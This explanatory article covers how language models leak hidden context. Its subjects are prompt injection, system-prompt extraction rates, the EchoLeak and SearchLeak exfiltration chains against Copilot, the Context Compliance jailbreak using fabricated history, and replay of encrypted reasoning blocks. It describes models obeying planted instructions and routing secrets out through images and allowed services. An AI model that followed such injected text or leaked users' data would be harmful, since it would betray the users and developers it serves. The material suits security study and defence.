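# Prompt injection and replayed context as ways to extract hidden information from language models

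## What is prompt injection, and what information are models not meant to reveal?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input, and the model follows it against the wishes of the software's developer or user. This can result in a rude reply, a deleted file or a leak. Leaks are possible because the input usually contains text the attacker isn't meant to see, such as the developer's instructions, someone's messages, a password, or the private reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

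Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) described a second route to that text in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They took encrypted reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had provided, sent it to weaker models from the same companies, and got those models to write it out in plain text. Both routes depend on how software puts together a request to a model.

### What the model receives

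A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software must include anything that should affect the answer in the text it sends with each request. That text is the model's context.

When a customer asks an online shop's assistant "Where is my parcel?", the shop's software sends the model more than the question. It starts with the developer instructions, or system prompt, which set the tone, lay down the refund rules and list subjects to avoid. Next come descriptions of tools, which are functions the software runs when the model calls them, such as a search of the order database. These are followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, the new question, and perhaps a help page that the software has looked up. If the model calls the order tool, the software adds the result, which includes the customer's name and address, and sends everything again. Many current models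 also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the visible answer, and the software may send back the trace from an earlier step too.

The software splits all this into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number, and joins them into one sequence. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. Providers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's words more weight than a sentence in a help page. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency that the right text can overcome. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to a widely used list of risks, describes the parts as arriving on one stream with "no enforced trust boundary between them".

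Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago. A carelessly written program builds its command by pasting in whatever the user typed as a name, so a "name" that contains part of a command can delete a table. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. The fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately and the database never treats the name as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wished for the same separation in language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still take it over. Separate slots in an interface help little when the model processes everything as one text. In April 2023, Willison added that the fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible"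 on the existing architecture. More than three years later, there is still no known clean equivalent, according to Respan's account of the list.

### Injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had published a set of examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The fixed part of the prompt was an instruction to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the fixed part that the text might contain tricks, and got the same result. Willison considered this a security flaw because companies were already building products by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever their users typed.

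In Goodside's example, the attacker types the text. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described and named indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the text in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a web page whose author has hidden a line asking AI assistants to put the reader's email address in a link. If the assistant does so, the reader sees a summary with a link and gives away the address by clicking it. The line does not have to be legible to humans. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* requires only that the model can parse the content.

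A person who injects instructions into their own chat can reach only what that chat contains, which is mostly the developer's text and their own. Indirect injection gives an attacker a way to reach information in someone else's context.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse or that its provider's policy forbids. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to build a weapon but give the same steps when the user asks for them as dialogue in a novel. This differs from prompt injection because the user has got around the model's own training, without an outsider adding text to the context or the user overriding a developer's task. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques that can each enable the other. The replay attack of 2026 combined them. The attackers moved a piece of stored context to a new place,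 then needed a jailbreak to make the model there write it out.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, draws the line elsewhere. Its lists of risks have no legal force, but many auditors and corporate buyers use them as a baseline. OWASP's *LLM01*, an early entry in its list for language models, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP (2026) published the current edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on 3 August. According to Respan's report of the text, prompt injection occurs when input to a model "alters the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend". The injection is direct if the input comes from the user or someone with the user's access, and indirect if it comes from an outside source that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is now a type of direct injection that aims to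 break the model's safety rules.

That definition is wider than the everyday sense of an attack. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) points out, it includes input from a legitimate user, so it covers a customer who confuses a chatbot by accident. For discussing theft of information, it is more useful to count only text that an attacker wrote and that the model follows. But OWASP has also widened the definition in a way that matters for theft. The 2025 entry referred to "user prompts", while the 2026 definition covers retrieved content, tool output, images, intermediate reasoning and persistent memory. Stored reasoning and memory entries are examples of reusable context, which software keeps after one request and supplies again later. An instruction that gets into them can take effect long after the attacker has gone.

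It is hard to say how often any of this happens. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but three quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote of practitioners. The other quarter comes from 7,714 collected incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Respan reports that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if the ranking used incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting the technique so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but practitioners overrating the danger would produce the same figures, and incident counts can't show which explanation is correct. The vote and the incident record agree on the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second, so the evidence for that harm is stronger than the evidence for prompt injection as a cause of it.

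### What is hidden, and from whom

Developers hide their instructions from users and rival developers. In 2022, Willison already expected that some start-ups would have little to protect except a carefully written prompt. OWASP called this kind of leak System Prompt Leakage until 2026, when it renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, by the security training company SecureFlag, explains that the new category also covers passages the software retrieves from policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call. SecureFlag gives the example of a support chatbot whose instructions send customers with a certain tier code to a premium service. Anyone who reads the instructions can pose as a premium customer. Even a bare list of tool names shows an attacker what to target.

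Security guidance gives little encouragement to developers who want this secrecy. The advice in SecureFlag's account is to assume that users can discover everything in the hidden context, to keep secrets out of it, and to have ordinary software outside the model check who may do what. On this view, the wording of a prompt is rarely worth defending, and a leak does serious damage only if the developer has already made another mistake.

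User data includes a person's messages, uploaded files, and memory, which is the set of notes some assistants keep about a person between conversations. The user wants all of it hidden from other users and from strangers. The software can insert a memory note into the context without showing it, so the user may not know what a given conversation contains. A good part of the user's data also belongs to other people. For example, an assistant that reads an inbox has the senders' words in its context, even though the senders had no choice about it.

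Models are also not meant to reveal credentials, such as passwords, access tokens, and the API keys with which one program identifies itself to another. The owner wants a credential hidden from everyone except the service it opens. Some credentials are in the context because a developer put them in the instructions. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of a chatbot whose instructions contain a secret key and an order never to reveal it. Others enter the context during a task, as when a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software for its user, opens a configuration file that contains a live key. nccdavid proposes treating the model itself as a possible attacker and denying it anything one would deny an attacker. A chatbot loses nothing under this rule, but a coding agent may need the key to do its job.

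The reasoning trace is the one item on the list that the provider hides from its own paying customers. Neither the user nor the developer whose software sends the request can read it in full, although it may contain text from both. One paragraph of a trace can repeat a line of the developer's instructions, a customer's address and a password from a file, so whoever obtains the trace may also get some of everything else on the list.

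### Why providers hide the reasoning

According to Panfilov and colleagues, most large providers have stopped sending reasoning traces in readable form and now return a summary or nothing readable. They give a commercial reason and a safety reason for this change.

The commercial reason is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or reasoning of another (the teacher). A competitor can distil from answers alone, but a reasoning trace also shows how the teacher split the problem, what it deduced along the way and which strategy it chose, and ordinary training can copy all of that directly. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, and trained a separate model to guess the missing reasoning from the visible answers and summaries. They then trained a small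 open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on those guesses. It scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, against 68.4% after training on the answers alone. The result covers only one student model and one test, but a gain of 7.6 points from imitated traces helps explain why a provider would guard the real ones.

The safety reason for hiding traces is that they are longer and more detailed than the answers and can include tool results, user data, clues to how the model decides what to refuse, and harmful material. Providers train models to keep dangerous information out of the answer, but they have a motive not to train directly on the trace's content because, as Panfilov and colleagues note, this could make the trace less useful for monitoring the model. A model may therefore reason at length about a dangerous subject and then refuse to share any of it, but anyone who can read the trace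 can still get the information.

Of the two reasons for keeping the trace secret, preventing distillation benefits the provider and containing harmful text benefits the public. While it holds, secrecy also protects a user whose password is in the trace, but it prevents that user from seeing that the password is there or removing it.

A provider that hides the reasoning trace still has to keep it somewhere, because a model works better on a long task when it can see its earlier reasoning. Storing the trace on the provider's side takes space and machinery, and the large providers have preferred to have the customer's software keep the trace and send it back. This arrangement follows from the stateless API. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a provider's model, and a stateless one keeps no record of the conversation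 on the server. The customer's software, called the client, has to resend the conversation with every request. On the tenth turn it sends the previous nine as well, and the model processes them all again.

This gives the customer control of the record. Client software can shorten an old conversation to save money, which is harmless, but it can also insert text into the model's earlier turns that the model never produced. The provider wants to prevent customers from reading or rewriting the reasoning trace, so it sends the trace to the client as an encrypted reasoning block, which the client returns unopened with the next request. Customers therefore hold a copy of the text the provider is hiding from them and need only the key to read it.

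### The routes out, and the two kinds of attacker

Hidden text can leak from a system through routes other than the visible answer. According to Respan's summary, the 2026 OWASP list includes the details a model passes to its tools, its reasoning traces, and the logs. The list also includes side channels, which are measurable by-products such as the length of a response or the time it takes. Attacks differ in the route they use and in who contributed each part of the request.

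| Who writes the prompt | Who supplies the context | Which model reads it | How the information leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, as a user of the application | The application's developer | The application's own model | In the visible answer |
| The attacker, in a web page, email or file | The victim and the victim's software | The victim's assistant | In a link, message or tool call that reaches the attacker |
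| The attacker | The attacker, with a reasoning block from their own earlier request | A weaker model from the same provider | In the weaker model's visible answer |
| The attacker | Another user, in a session log that the attacker has copied | A weaker model from the same provider | In the weaker model's visible answer |
| The attacker, in an earlier request whose stored reasoning carries the instruction | The victim, who resumes a shared session | The victim's model | In an action, such as uploading a file |
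| The victim, in ordinary use | The victim and the victim's software | The victim's usual model | In the length or timing of the response |

The third and fourth rows differ in only one cell, and that difference determines who is harmed. Panfilov and colleagues call the attacker in the third row a first-party attacker. This attacker sends requests to a strong model, collects the encrypted blocks that come back, and tries to extract their contents. The attacker already knows the question and the answer and wants the reasoning between them, either to train a rival model or to recover material that the answer left out. The attack harms the provider, or the public if the material is dangerous.

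A third-party attacker starts with someone else's blocks. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, for instance so that others can reproduce a result, and these logs include the blocks. The attacker wants the other person's keys, passwords and private details. This kind of attacker can also plant a block that contains an instruction and wait for somebody to resume the session, as in the fifth row.

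In the paper's threat model, both attackers work with only an ordinary customer's access. They can't see the provider's servers and don't have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both need a model that can read the block and that they can prompt to write it out.

Panfilov and colleagues list distillation among the first-party attacks, but an attacker who aims to distil a model is not always a first party. They point out that a competitor could distil from blocks gathered from published logs, leaving the original users to pay for the reasoning. Because that competitor would never send a request to the strong model, a provider watching that model for suspicious traffic might see nothing.

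## How can a prompt make a single model disclose what is in its context?

The simplest way to get a developer's instructions out of a model is to ask for them. When the online shop's assistant applies a £50 refund limit, the sentence setting that limit is in its context word for word. Customers often ask models to repeat, summarise and translate text, and a model does this the same way whether the text came from the customer or the developer. The assistant can therefore restate the refund rule using abilities it already needs for its job.

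Developers often add a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions secret. This sentence is only more text in the context, so it makes the model more likely to refuse but doesn't guarantee it. The effect depends on how the request is worded, because the model learned to refuse from examples, and a request that looks like routine editing resembles those examples less than a blunt demand does. Users can also work out some rules from the model's answers. For example, a customer can find a chatbot's refund limit by asking for £40, then £50, then £60, until it refuses.

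### Measuring how often it works

Early evidence came mostly from people who posted what they said was a product's hidden prompt, and readers could rarely check it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested the attack on prompts they already knew. They gave 853 test prompts from three public collections to 11 models as secret instructions, then asked the models to repeat what they had seen. They wrote five such requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Running all of these requests against one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

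They counted success in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the secret prompt to appear in the attacker's guess. Since a changed capital letter is enough to spoil an exact match, they also used an approximate one:

LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

p is the secret prompt, g is the guess, and |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt. LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. So a guess passes if it contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

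On the approximate measure, the attack recovered between 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest open model tested. It recovered 86% from GPT-4. Exact matches were rarer, at 43% to 74%. One version of the open model Vicuna had 94% approximate matches but only 43% exact ones, so small copying errors probably explain much of the difference. GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat use markers to separate the developer's text from the user's, but they leaked about as much as models without such markers.

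Unlike those 11 models, Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, had been told to keep its prompt secret. Zhang and colleagues couldn't extract the prompt by asking in English, probably because a filter blocked any reply that contained the prompt's own words. When they asked for a Japanese translation, Bing Chat provided it, and they translated it back. A model that can transform text on request can usually transform its instructions too, so a filter for exact wording offers limited protection.

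*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API. Every model received the same developer instructions, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even in a poem, a translation or a game. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

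The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82% of the list. The share is 86% without the 17 models that couldn't take part, for instance because they produced only audio. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, and a request to rewrite them in simpler English worked on 67 of the rest. The agent tried French first and dropped each model once it had leaked, so the counts can't show whether French works better than any other language.

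The 50 models that did not reveal the code include the newest from several large companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Slightly older models from the same families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, all revealed it. Late in the campaign, the researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations with the hardest models and extracted one more code. Recent training seems to have made this kind of secret harder to extract.

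Progress is uneven, though, since GPT-5 didn't leak the code but GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did. Serpa and colleagues recorded whether each model leaked at least once and didn't repeat every technique on every model, so chance may explain some of these differences. Their count also can't be compared directly with the 2023 rates, which measured how many prompts a fixed list of requests could recover from one model.

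A random code is also an unusual secret, and a model might reveal it more readily than text labelled as a password. But a model can withhold a code completely and still do its work, which is harder with a page of rules that it has to follow in every reply. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction as a leak if it has the same meaning as the original, even if no sentence matches. Some of the 50 models that did not reveal the code might well fail that test.

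Because all 363 models were told to keep the code secret, the experiment can't show how much that order helped. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) compared protected and unprotected instructions on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It scored how close the extracted text was in meaning to the real instructions, with 1 for identical texts. A plain "do not reveal" order lowered the average score by 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. Adding a long description of known attack techniques to the instructions lowered the average to 0.587. These scores don't measure the share of the text that leaked, since even unrelated prompts for similar assistants would have some meaning in common.

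*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes instead that protective instructions are effective, although it rates GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as highly vulnerable without them. The two studies used different models and attacks, which may explain the disagreement. The 296 leaked codes are more useful evidence for a developer, because they show that protective instructions failed at least once on each of those models, even if they may well reduce the number of leaks.

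### Telling a real extraction from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can also make them up. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes trying to extract the providers' own system prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models and from Claude through their APIs. By his account, neither has one when a customer uses it that way. Both replied that they had one, and when he pressed them they produced plausible but invented text.

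An attacker who doesn't know the real prompt can check an extraction by comparing the outputs of different requests. The outputs should match if the model is copying its prompt and vary if it is making one up. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to train a small model on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew. The model compared each extraction with others from the same prompt to estimate how much of the true prompt it contained. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for most of the language models they examined.

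The other method is to compare the extracted text with a known one. Zhang and colleagues could do this for Claude 3 because Anthropic had published a version of its system prompt. The extracted prompt was close to the published one but lacked three sentences and had one extra. The same differences appeared when they extracted the prompt through other languages. They concluded that Anthropic had plausibly edited the prompt after publishing it. This is reasonable, because a model inventing text would be unlikely to leave out the same three sentences each time.

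Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence when the text is generic. Zheng and colleagues built an agent, JustAsk, that chooses among 28 kinds of request based on what has worked on the model so far. They ran it on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter and reported success on all of them. For most of these models they had no real prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as a success if the model's answers were similar enough to one another. They classified 68% of the results as weak, meaning a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and only 2% as verbatim.

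A model without any system prompt could produce such a text repeatedly, because it learned in training how assistants describe themselves. If Green is right, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test may have had no provider prompt to extract. The study also shows that a model can be consistently wrong, since 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the agent asked.

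Zheng and colleagues checked some of their results. Their extraction from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published, and a prompt from the coding agent Claude Code scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the program's files. In a test with known prompts, agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.94. But a real prompt existed in all of these cases. They did not test models known to have no prompt, which would show how often invented prompts agree well enough to pass. They also concede that, for models without a public prompt, their score measures agreement and not accuracy. Their claim of full or nearly full recovery from all 41 models is therefore much stronger than their evidence.

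The random code in the Serpa experiment avoids the problem. If the code can contain capital letters, small letters and digits, there are 62¹⁶ possibilities, or about 5 × 10²⁸, so a model that prints the right one has copied it. Developers can test their own products the same way by planting a random string in the instructions and searching for it in replies.

### Stealing from someone else's context

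In direct extraction, the attacker reads the model's reply. An attacker who plants text in another person's email doesn't see the reply, so they need another way to get the information out.

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise the week's messages about a supplier. The software searches the mailbox and adds the matching messages to the context. One is from an attacker and asks the model to include in its reply a picture whose web address contains the latest contract price, which is in another of the retrieved messages. If the model does so, the employee's browser tries to load the picture from the attacker's server, which logs the address with the price in it. The employee sees a summary and perhaps a broken image.

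Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names the three conditions for this kind of theft. The system has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that carries data to the attacker. Removing any of them breaks the chain:

- If the assistant can search only public pages, the attacker's server receives nothing worth stealing.
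- If the assistant can read only text that the employee wrote, the attacker has no way to deliver the request.
- If the software shows replies as plain text and the model has no tools that reach the outside, the price appears on the employee's screen and goes no further.

The outgoing channel is easy to overlook because the model doesn't need an email tool. A link, an image or a search query is enough if it leads to a server that the attacker can read. Closing the channel prevents the theft, but the planted text could still do other damage, such as distorting the summary. All three conditions are hard to remove from an office assistant, because people buy it to read their mail, handle messages from outside and connect to other services.

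### EchoLeak: an email that the victim never had to open

In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs published an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. It received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Aim Labs describes the steps of the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

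The attacker sends the victim an email from any address. Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, to block it before it reached Copilot. The researchers wrote their email as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. An instruction to a colleague and an instruction to a model can have exactly the same wording, so a classifier that examines only the text has little evidence to tell them apart.

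Next, Copilot has to retrieve the email. Such search systems commonly split long documents into pieces, represent each piece as a point in a space of meanings, and select the points nearest to the user's question. They would retrieve a short email about one subject for only a few questions, so the researchers sent a long email with many sections. Each section had a common office subject as its heading, such as leave or staff induction, and repeated the instructions. The researchers didn't know the details of Copilot's search engine, but in their demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

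The victim then asks Copilot an ordinary question. The context now holds the victim's own material and text from the attacker's email, which contains an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, because a message from outside the company has directed the model to data inside it, and he considers it the central flaw. Copilot had permission to read the data and the attacker did not, but once both texts were in one context, the model followed the attacker's instruction with the victim's permissions.

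Microsoft had also set up two barriers to stop data from being sent out. The first removed links and images with outside addresses from Copilot's replies, but it recognised only one of the notations a model can use to write them, so the researchers used another. They chose an image over a link because a browser loads images automatically, without the victim having to click.

The second barrier was the page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but several Microsoft services were, and the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address. A service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service did so without one. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams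 passed the secret on to the attacker's server. In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the victim wouldn't see where the answer had come from.

"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. The attacker can then take whatever is in the context, such as the earlier conversation and the files that Copilot has retrieved for the answer. This can be very sensitive, but it is less than the whole mailbox.

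Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected. Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. EchoLeak added a complete route through several defences that the industry regarded as good practice. Those defences tried to spot each bad email or address as it appeared, but left all three conditions in place.

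### SearchLeak: the same theft through a link

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, described a similar attack through Copilot's enterprise search page. The attack starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The search page took its query from the link, and Copilot treated that query as instructions, so a victim who clicked the link submitted the attacker's text as their own request. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

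Microsoft turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its reply. The browser displayed the reply as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address from its own servers. Varonis notes that the attack needed all three flaws. Without the first, the attacker couldn't get the image into the reply; without the second, the browser would have shown it as text; and without the third, the policy would have blocked the request.

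SearchLeak required a click, unlike EchoLeak, but gave the attacker more control. EchoLeak worked only when a user's question happened to retrieve the attacker's email, and the attacker did not choose what else the question retrieved. In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the search and could target a message likely to contain a login code. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Microsoft rated the SearchLeak flaw critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

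Microsoft has fixed both attack chains. In each, the data left through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed the browser to contact, and that service would contact any server specified in a request. A list of permitted domains stops data from leaving this way only if no service on the list will fetch an address chosen by an attacker.

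## Why can stored context be replayed outside its own conversation?

A provider that runs a stateless API has no stored conversation to compare a request with. The client labels each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, and the server can't check those labels. If a client adds a message in which the online shop's assistant promises a £500 refund, the model will treat the promise as its own earlier words.

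Whether the shop's customers can do this depends on where the shop keeps the conversation. If the shop stores it on its own server, a customer can only add new messages. If the shop's web page keeps the transcript in the browser and sends all of it with each message, a customer can edit it first. Anyone with their own API account can send whatever history they like.

### A conversation that never took place

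*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) introduces a jailbreak called the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker sends the model a short, invented exchange in which the model has already discussed a forbidden subject, said it is willing to go further, and asked whether the user wants the forbidden material. The attacker's last message accepts the offer.

This attack needs only access to the conversation history, whereas many earlier jailbreaks needed elaborate instructions or a computer search for a string of characters that would defeat the model's training. The last message is harmless by itself, and a refusal would contradict what the model appears to have just said. In Microsoft's blog post about the attack, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), Russinovich adds that many systems focus their safety training on the user's latest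 input and accept the history with very little checking.

Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. They set 11 tasks, such as writing ransomware, giving a recipe for the poison ricin and producing a profane rant. They made five attempts at each task, checked the results by hand, and counted a success if any attempt produced the forbidden content. The attack worked on at least one task for every model except the two Llama-2 models. It worked on all 11 tasks for Meta's newer Llama 3.1 models, but failed on five for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Most of the successes came on the first attempt.

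That way of counting favours the attack, since one success in five tries scores the same as five. Russinovich and Salem also report no comparison with plain requests, so some models might have written the rant anyway. The ricin recipe is better evidence, because developers train models hard to refuse that kind of request. The tested models are all old, so the results don't show how often the attack works on current ones. The weakness in the API doesn't depend on the model, though, because even if a newer model may be better at refusing, the text alone still doesn't distinguish an invented turn from a real one.

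Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The provider can keep the conversation on its own server, as Copilot and ChatGPT do. According to Microsoft, this makes those two products immune to the attack, but storing every customer's conversations is expensive. Alternatively, the provider can sign the history. Its server computes a check value from the conversation and a secret key, sends the value to the client with the reply, and verifies it when the conversation comes back. An edit to any earlier turn would produce a mismatch.

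Neither remedy works for an open model that people run on their own computers, because the user controls the entire input. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model itself, but a user who has the weights might be able to remove it. For commercial APIs, signing the whole history would also stop honest clients from shortening their conversations, unless the provider offered another way to do it.

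### How a reasoning block travels

The large providers have long protected one part of the history, the reasoning trace. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes the contents of an encrypted reasoning block. One field holds either a readable summary written by a different model or nothing. Another field, the signature, holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. If the client adds text to a readable field that arrived empty, the server ignores that text and uses the encrypted copy.

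Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant where a parcel is. The block then makes the following journey over two requests:

1. The shop's software sends the question with the developer instructions and a description of the order search. The model writes a reasoning trace, decides that it needs the order record, and calls the search tool.
2. The provider's server encrypts the trace and returns it with the tool call. It doesn't need to keep a copy of either.
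3. The shop's software runs the search. It then sends a second request with everything from the first, plus the unopened block, the tool call and the order record.
4. The server decrypts the block and puts the trace back into the context at the point where the model wrote it. The model carries on from there and tells the customer where the parcel is.

The encryption protects the trace only on its way to the client and back. By the time the model processes the second request, the trace is ordinary text in its context, like the question and the order record. The model doesn't need the key, and it can repeat part of the trace as easily as part of the question.

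Anthropic requires the client to return the block in this example because the model is still in the middle of one answer. In later turns, returning old blocks is optional but recommended. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives similar advice and adds that returning the reasoning lowers costs.

Giving the block to the client saves storage costs, and it also serves customers who don't want the provider to keep their data. According to its API reference, OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning to customers who have turned off storage and to organisations on its zero data retention programme, under which the company agrees not to keep their data. Storing reasoning traces on its own servers would defeat the purpose of that programme. These customers can have continuity between requests only if they keep the trace themselves and send it back.

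### What authenticated encryption proves

Ordinary encryption hides a message but doesn't necessarily reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Authenticated encryption does both jobs. It can also protect extra information that travels alongside the message without being secret, which cryptographers call associated data. In outline, the server performs these two operations:

Encrypt(K, n, a, m) → (c, t)

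Decrypt(K, n, a, c, t) → m, or an error

K is the provider's secret key, m is the reasoning trace, and n is the nonce, a number the server uses only once so that identical traces don't produce identical blocks. The associated data is a, the encrypted trace is c, and the tag is t, a short check value that depends on all the rest. If anyone changes even one bit of n, a or c, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. An outsider without K has no practical way to produce a valid tag.

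A successful decryption therefore shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the block belongs in the conversation it arrived in. A doctor's note with a genuine signature but no patient name has the same weakness, because anyone can hand it in.

The provider can use the associated data, a, to tie a block to its conversation. If a contains only the model's name and a version number, and the server reads both from the block, a will be the same wherever the client sends the block, so decryption will succeed in any conversation. The server can instead compute a from the customer's account and all the messages before the block, then compute it again from each new request. If someone moves the block to another account or conversation, the two values of a will differ and the tag won't match. This method, called context binding, works only if the server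 takes the account and messages from the new request, because a copy inside the block would travel with it.

According to Panfilov and colleagues, the authentication is meant to prevent customers from steering a model with manipulated reasoning. Without context binding, it only partly does this. An attacker can't forge a reasoning trace, but can replay a real one by having a model produce a suitable trace in a harmless conversation, then moving it, unaltered and with its tag still valid, to a conversation where it does damage.

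### Green's experiments

Matthew Green was connecting an AI agent to Claude when he got an error message about a signature in a "thinking" block. He wondered why anyone would sign a model's thoughts and spent a weekend finding out. He published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on 29 May 2026.

Whenever Green changed any of the scrambled data in a block from OpenAI or Anthropic, the server rejected the block with a recognisable error. Anthropic's blocks have several scrambled fields, and he also couldn't replace one with the matching field from another block. The blocks were longer when the model reasoned for longer. He concluded from this behaviour that they contained authenticated encryption. He guessed that OpenAI's format followed Fernet, a published standard for encrypted tokens. He also found that Anthropic's "signature" field didn't seem to contain a signature in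 the cryptographic sense.

He then reused the blocks elsewhere without altering them. Both companies accepted an old block later in the same session, in a different session, and in a session on a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another. He called the Claude models "fussy" about this.

The lack of an error didn't prove that the model had received the trace, since a server can decrypt a block and then leave it out of the context. Anthropic's server does something similar for older models, removing reasoning from earlier turns without reporting an error. So Green tested whether the model could reproduce some of the hidden text. He had GPT-5.5 reason about a nine-digit US social security number, then replayed the block in a new session on another account. The model there produced the same number, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned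 it.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so coincidence is unlikely unless the number was a stock example that the model often produces. The result shows that a replayed block can affect what a model writes, even in a stranger's account, but not how often this happens. Green reports that most replayed blocks had no visible effect, and he gives no rate for the exceptions.

Green didn't manage to turn this into a way of reading blocks. He asked a model to think about a secret without revealing it, then replayed the block in a new session and tried to persuade the model to write the secret out. He found some evidence that the secret was in the block, but the model mostly followed the original instruction and withheld it. Green remained convinced that some wording would work, and published partly so that someone else could look for it. He did extract test secrets by measuring block length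 and response time, which doesn't require reading a block.

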